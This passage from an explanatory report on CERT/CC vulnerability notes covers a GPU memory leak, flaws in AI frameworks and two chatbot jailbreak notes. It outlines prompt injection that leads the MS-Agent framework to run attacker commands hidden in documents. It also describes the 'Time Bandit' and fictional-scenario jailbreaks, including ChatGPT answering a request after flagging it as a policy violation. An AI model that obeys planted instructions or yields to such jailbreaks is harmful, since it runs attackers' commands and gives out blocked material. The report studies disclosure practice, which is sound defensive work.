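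AMD expects the mode to slow down GPUs that would otherwise run several programs at once, and the slowdown grows with the number of programs. Clearing the data adds a smaller slowdown. Someone who uses a computer alone may have little reason to accept this. Operators of shared servers would benefit most from the mode, though they would probably also lose the most performance.

AMD last revised the bulletin in July 2025, when drivers for some older cards were still planned for October. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* covers a related leak with the same fix. Its February 2026 revision lists new drivers for several processors with built-in graphics, but still gives only target dates for the RX 5000 and 6000 series Windows drivers.

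Imagination Technologies (2023) reported in the January 2024 entry of its public list of driver flaws that LeftoverLocals affected releases up to and including 23.2. The company fixed its drivers and firmware, but its customers still had to install the new release on their own devices.

Qualcomm's January patch covered the Adreno 630 family of GPUs, according to SC Media, but the older Adreno 540 might still have been vulnerable. Qualcomm didn't give TechRepublic's readers a complete list of affected devices. Apple confirmed that the flaw affected the iPhone 12 and M2 MacBook Air, according to 9to5Mac, but Apple hadn't told Trail of Bits which older devices had received patches.

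Linux distributors had to wait for the GPU makers. Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-4969* (2024) still marked the firmware package in every listed release "Vulnerable, fix deferred" in July 2024, partly because Ubuntu didn't know whether AMD's fix would arrive through that package. Red Hat's *CVE-2023-4969 hw* (2023), a tracking page opened six weeks before the leak became public, still had the status "NEW" in September 2025. These labels may be out of date, but they do little to help an administrator find out whether a machine is safe.

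### Why was there only one CVE ID?

CERT/CC used one CVE ID for all the makers by attaching it to the standards their GPUs support. In the CVE record shown on GCVE, CERT/CC lists the affected products as OpenCL up to version 3.0.11 and Vulkan up to version 1.3.224, both from the Khronos Group, and doesn't name any GPU maker as the vendor. This gave AMD, Imagination and the Linux distributors a common label, even though their fixes were different.

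The standards are an awkward choice of affected product, however. NVIDIA's GPU supports both and didn't leak in the tests, so a GPU could follow the standards without leaking. Vulkan's specification even prohibited the leak, if Trail of Bits is right. Apple's devices leaked through its own programming framework, Metal, which isn't in CERT/CC's list of affected products. A scanner that relied on this list could flag a safe NVIDIA machine and miss a vulnerable MacBook. The NVD's entry is more useful for scanning because it adds Imagination's driver releases and dozens of AMD products.

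A later leak, caused by a flaw in AMD's Linux drivers, has its own ID, CVE-2024-36353. Sorensen and others reported it, and AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE* (2025) describes it as leftover data in global memory, the GPU's larger main store. An administrator can act on this entry more easily than on the one for LeftoverLocals, because AMD says Linux kernel version 6.10 contains the fix.

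### What was left to developers and users?

In VU#446598, CERT/CC told users to check the vendors' statements and keep their devices up to date. It told developers to install vendor updates, use the latest libraries and security features, and review how their applications handle private data on GPUs. It had no single patch to recommend, and it expected a lasting solution to require work from hardware makers, library developers, programmers, system integrators and standards bodies.

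As a more specific workaround, Trail of Bits advised developers to make every kernel erase its local memory before it finishes. This is difficult in practice because the relevant code is often deep inside a library the developer didn't write. The compiler may also remove the erasing step because it appears to do nothing useful. Most users can't tell whether an application puts sensitive data in local memory. For them, the simplest protection on an unpatched machine is to avoid sharing its GPU with people or programs they don't trust.

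## How has CERT/CC handled flaws in chatbots and AI software?

Most of CERT/CC's notes don't concern AI. One page of its *Vulnerability Notes Database* lists 15 notes published from September 23 to October 14, 2026, on products that include certificate-checking libraries, online shop software and a cruise line's door controller. Going by their titles, two of the 15 concern AI tools: Bisheng, a platform for building applications on language models, and Kotaemon, a program for asking questions about documents. That is 13%, far more than the 1.57% Maugeri found among CVE records, but the sample is small enough that one more or one fewer AI note would change the share by almost seven percentage points, and three weeks is too short to show a trend.

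Both notes describe access control flaws. Attackers can bypass Bisheng's login, and Kotaemon doesn't properly check who is allowed to use its chat functions. Programmers were making these mistakes long before language models existed. Several of CERT/CC's other AI notes from 2025 and 2026 also describe ordinary programming mistakes, while two from 2025 describe ways to bypass chatbots' safety rules through conversation.

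### Ordinary flaws in AI software

In its guide to common challenges, CERT/CC says that many AI developers badly underestimate how hostile the environment around their software will be. They also build on other people's components, including trained models that most code-analysis tools can't examine. Updating can be difficult if a system depends on a specific version of a library or model.

These problems are visible in the four cases below. In three of them, the attacker's starting point is a model that someone else downloads.

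| Software and note | Type of flaw | CVE ID | Vendor's response to CERT/CC | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch Lightning, VU#252619 (April 2025) | Unsafe loading of saved files | None listed | None by publication | Mitigations only in the note |
| MS-Agent, VU#431821 (March 2026) | Command injection | CVE-2026-2256 | None | Mitigations only in the note |
| SGLang, VU#915947 (April 2026) | Code injection through a template | CVE-2026-5760 | None | No patch in the note, but probably fixed in 0.5.11 |
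| Hugging Face Transformers, VU#456290 (September 2026) | Saving remote code before the user consents | CVE-2026-80047 | None at first, then a detailed statement | Fixed in 5.17.0 |

PyTorch Lightning, a framework for training AI models, saves a model's progress in files called checkpoints and later turns them back into objects that the program can use, a step called deserialization. These files can contain code as well as numbers, so loading a stranger's checkpoint can run code that the stranger wrote. PyTorch, the library that PyTorch Lightning is built on, has a "weights only" setting that limits what a file can load, but PyTorch Lightning didn't require it. Kasimir Schulz of the security company HiddenLayer found five places where this caused a vulnerability, as described in CERT/CC's *Multiple deserialization vulnerabilities in PyTorch Lightning 2.4.0 and earlier versions* (2025).

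CERT/CC notified the vendor, Lightning AI, on April 10, 2024, and published the note 358 days later, almost eight times its standard embargo. CERT/CC still had no statement from the company at that point, and it doesn't explain the wait.

CERT/CC therefore told users to check where files came from and whether they had valid signatures, analyze them before loading, open untrusted ones in an isolated environment, and always use the weights-only setting. This advice is sensible, but it leaves users with a lot of work. Always using the weights-only setting is particularly awkward because the unsafe loading happens inside PyTorch Lightning's own code, which most users didn't write.

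CERT/CC's record for the note also still listed no CVE IDs in September 2026. CERT/CC gave the five flaws its own numbers, VU#252619.1 to VU#252619.5. HiddenLayer's *Unsafe Deserialization in DeepSpeed utility function when loading the model file* (2025), published the same day as the note, gives one of the flaws a CVSS score of 7.8 and classifies it as CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data.

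Later CVE records suggest that the problem persisted. *CVE-2026-31221* (2026), listed in the open-source vulnerability database OSV, describes unsafe checkpoint loading in PyTorch Lightning up to version 2.6.0 and gives it a severity score of 8.8. It is unclear whether this overlaps with the flaws Schulz reported. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-58659* describes another flaw, in versions up to 2.6.5, that lets a malicious checkpoint bypass the weights-only protection. The developers have fixed this flaw in the code, but before the fix, users who relied only on the setting CERT/CC recommended would still have been exposed.

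SGLang, an open-source program for running language models on a server, had a similar problem with files that users might assume were just data. A model file can include a template for arranging text before the model processes it. SGLang didn't restrict what code the template could run, so an attacker could use a malicious model file to take over the server. *CVE-2026-5760* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists a severity score of 9.8, which is "critical."

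CERT/CC got no response from SGLang's maintainers. It recommended processing templates in a sandbox, which would stop them from running arbitrary code. Without a patch, operators would have to make this change to SGLang's code themselves. In *CVE-2026-5760*, the cloud security company Wiz lists only versions before 0.5.11 as affected, which implies that the maintainers fixed the flaw in that release. In its April 27 revision, CERT/CC still said it had obtained no patch.

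In July 2026, CERT/CC published a second SGLang note, VU#281278, describing six more flaws, each with its own CVE ID. Depending on the flaw, an attacker could run code, read files, steal credentials or copy the model's weights, in most cases without logging in. CERT/CC again failed to coordinate with the maintainers and had no patch, but this time operators could take most of the recommended precautions themselves, such as keeping SGLang off untrusted networks and disabling functions they didn't use.

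According to the same note, SGLang's maintainers had started replacing the unsafe file handling behind some of its flaws, although the unsafe option was still on by default. As with Apple, which replied late in the LeftoverLocals case, a vendor that doesn't answer CERT/CC may still be fixing part of the problem, but users have no easy way to find out.

### When an AI agent runs an attacker's commands

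MS-Agent, from the ModelScope project, is a framework for AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. One of its tools lets the agent run commands on the computer. MS-Agent checks them against a list of forbidden patterns, but an attacker can get around the list. If the agent reads a document containing hidden instructions, it may run the attacker's commands, according to CERT/CC's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026).

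The case fits NVIDIA's argument that CVE IDs belong to applications and frameworks. The attacker manipulates the language model, but the damage happens because MS-Agent lets the model's output reach the computer without an adequate check. OSV's *CVE-2026-2256* (2026) shows that CERT/CC itself assigned the ID to ModelScope's framework.

The record's score is only 6.5, or "medium," because it is based on limited damage to confidentiality and integrity and none to availability. That is hard to reconcile with CERT/CC's warning that an attacker could run any command the agent could, change system files and steal data. If all three kinds of damage were rated high, the score would be 9.8, the same as SGLang's. An organization that fixes flaws in order of score could leave MS-Agent until much later.

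CERT/CC notified ModelScope on January 15, 2026, and published its note 46 days later without a statement or patch from the company. It advised using MS-Agent only where the content it reads is trusted, checked or cleaned up. That rule would make an agent that summarizes outside documents much less useful. Operators can more easily follow CERT/CC's other advice to isolate the agent and give it as few permissions as possible. CERT/CC also recommended replacing the list of forbidden commands with a strict list of allowed ones, which the developers would have to do. CERT/CC had not revised the note by August 12, 2026.

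### What a vendor's reply changed

Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, maintains Transformers, a widely used library for running and training models. Some models come with extra Python code, and the library asks users whether they trust that code before running it. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes a flaw that made the library save a file of code to the user's computer before asking. If the user refused, the code didn't run, but the file stayed on the disk.

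CERT/CC notified Hugging Face on August 4, 2026, and published its note on September 1, 28 days later. CERT/CC gives no reason for the short interval, though the 45-day period may have started with an earlier report. The first version of the note had no statement from Hugging Face and no patch, so users again had to rely on mitigations, in this case avoiding untrusted model repositories and clearing out the folder where the library stores downloaded code.

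Hugging Face released a fix on September 9. By September 24, CERT/CC had revised the note to recommend the new version, include the company's statement, and correct the range of affected versions from 4.49.0 through 5.8.1 to 4.57.0 through 5.16.1. The original range had left out some vulnerable versions, such as 5.16.1, and included some unaffected ones, such as 4.50. The mistake shows the kind of error that can remain in a note when a vendor doesn't reply before publication.

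Hugging Face also disputed how serious the flaw was. CISA had added a score of 7.8 to the CVE record, based on a complete loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Hugging Face gave it 4.3, because the user still had to consent before any code ran. The lower score seems more reasonable given the behavior both sides agree on.

The higher score would make more sense if the saved code could run later without proper consent. CERT/CC says this could happen when the library reuses stored files. Hugging Face replies that each storage path includes a unique identifier for the exact version of the repository, so files from two repositories on its site can't be confused. It asked for a working demonstration if the reporter had one. CERT/CC's revised note includes both the warning and Hugging Face's objection.

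### Two notes on chatbot jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of getting a chatbot to produce material its developer has tried to block, such as instructions for making weapons. The attacker doesn't have to break into a computer and may be a user typing into the ordinary chat window.

In January 2025, CERT/CC published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (VU#733789). The bypass, called "Time Bandit," exploits the chatbot's confusion about historical time. Dave Kuszmar reported it, and CERT/CC reproduced it several times. During these tests, ChatGPT removed the request and displayed a warning that it violated usage policies, but then answered it anyway.

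CERT/CC notified OpenAI on December 16, 2024, and published its note 45 days later, without a CVE ID. According to the note, OpenAI "has mitigated this vulnerability." The note quotes a spokesperson who thanked CERT/CC for the disclosure and said the company was constantly making its models more robust, but didn't describe a particular change. However, the note's vendor section lists OpenAI's status as "unknown" and says CERT/CC received no statement from the company.

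CERT/CC published the second note, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, in April 2025. Kuszmar reported the first bypass, which uses fictional scenarios. Jacob Liddle reported the second, which uses questions about how the chatbot should refuse a request. CERT/CC says the first worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's service, and the second on all of these except Meta AI.

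Almost the same wording worked on every affected service. CERT/CC considered each jailbreak low in severity but thought that such a widespread weakness increased the risk.

The companies had different amounts of time to respond:

| Company | Notified in 2025 | Days before publication | Response in the vendor section |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | March 6 | 50 | Called it a traditional jailbreak |
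| Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI | March 6 | 50 | No statement |
| Meta | March 18 | 38 | No statement |
| X | April 8 | 17 | No statement |
| Microsoft | Not listed | Unknown | Not listed |

CERT/CC says "various" vendors provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but it published only DeepSeek's statement and doesn't name the ones that made changes. Microsoft may have replied outside the process recorded in the vendor section, or CERT/CC may never have contacted it.

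DeepSeek didn't accept that the problem was an "architectural-level vulnerability." It said the model had made up the supposedly secret settings in the example DeepSeek received, so no real information had leaked. But it agreed that this was a jailbreak and promised to keep improving its protections. CERT/CC's vendor section marks DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first bypass, even though the main text lists it as affected.

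Unlike the Transformers fix, these fixes give users no version number to check and nothing to install, because the companies change the services on their own servers. CERT/CC reports no retest in either note, so readers have to rely on the companies' statements. A change that blocks one bypass may leave others open. Three months after CERT/CC said OpenAI had mitigated Time Bandit, it published another bypass from the same researcher that worked on ChatGPT.

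### Is a jailbreak a vulnerability?

CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability requires behavior that lets someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The policy in the ChatGPT case was explicit, since the service displayed a warning that the request broke its rules, but it is less clear that those rules are a *security* policy. In the SGLang case, an attacker takes control of someone else's computer, whereas a jailbroken chatbot gives its own user a forbidden answer, and any harm to other people comes later.

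CERT/CC reasons that the chatbot's answer might help the user write phishing emails or malware, and that using a legitimate service can hide the activity. Both are recognizable security concerns. Instructions for making drugs are also harmful, but calling them a security problem uses the term too broadly. If every rule about a chatbot's answers counted as a security policy, a reply that broke a rule against rudeness could count as a vulnerability.

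The definition includes the jailbreaks in these notes if "security" covers preventing misuse of the service, but that doesn't mean they should get CVE IDs. Neither note lists a CVE ID. CERT/CC doesn't say why, but the reason could be the CVE Program's guidance against treating every bypass of an imperfect detection technique as a vulnerability.

It is also unclear how often a safeguard has to fail before the failures count as a vulnerability. Spring and colleagues' idea of an acceptable error rate would help, but neither note gives a success rate or specifies how many failures a company should tolerate.

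### A separate process for AI flaws

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* argues that AI needs its own disclosure process, modeled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure but not limited to security. Sven Cattell, who works with the AI security community AI Village, wrote it with Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, who were at Hugging Face. They point out that people who find harmful behavior in an AI model have mostly had to report it case by case, without the established system for software vulnerabilities.

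Their definition of a flaw covers unexpected behavior outside a model's stated purpose and scope. This could include a hiring model treating similar applicants differently because of their race, even if nobody attacked the model and no data leaked. A report of that behavior would fit FLARE-AI better than CERT/CC's own form.

The process proposed by Cattell and colleagues would extend "model cards," the documents in which developers describe their models, to give outsiders a standard for judging a model's behavior. The scope of the process could expand as people found new problems. An independent panel would settle disputes over whether a report described a real flaw, and automated checks would help verify reports.

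Parts of this would have helped with the 2025 jailbreak notes. A panel could have ruled on DeepSeek's objection, and repeated automated tests could have measured how often each bypass worked and whether the companies' changes reduced failures. But a developer that writes its own model description could make the stated purpose so narrow or vague that few reports qualify. Much would depend on who could expand the scope and whether companies accepted the panel's decisions.

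At first, little practical evidence supported the proposal. Cattell says in AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* that the proposal came out of discussions at the first Generative Red Team, an event where participants looked for flaws in language models. He describes the changes as the minimum needed to reuse the CVE process for machine learning. He says the paper doesn't discuss the drawbacks, "mostly because it's untested," and that the organizers were testing parts of the process at the second event.
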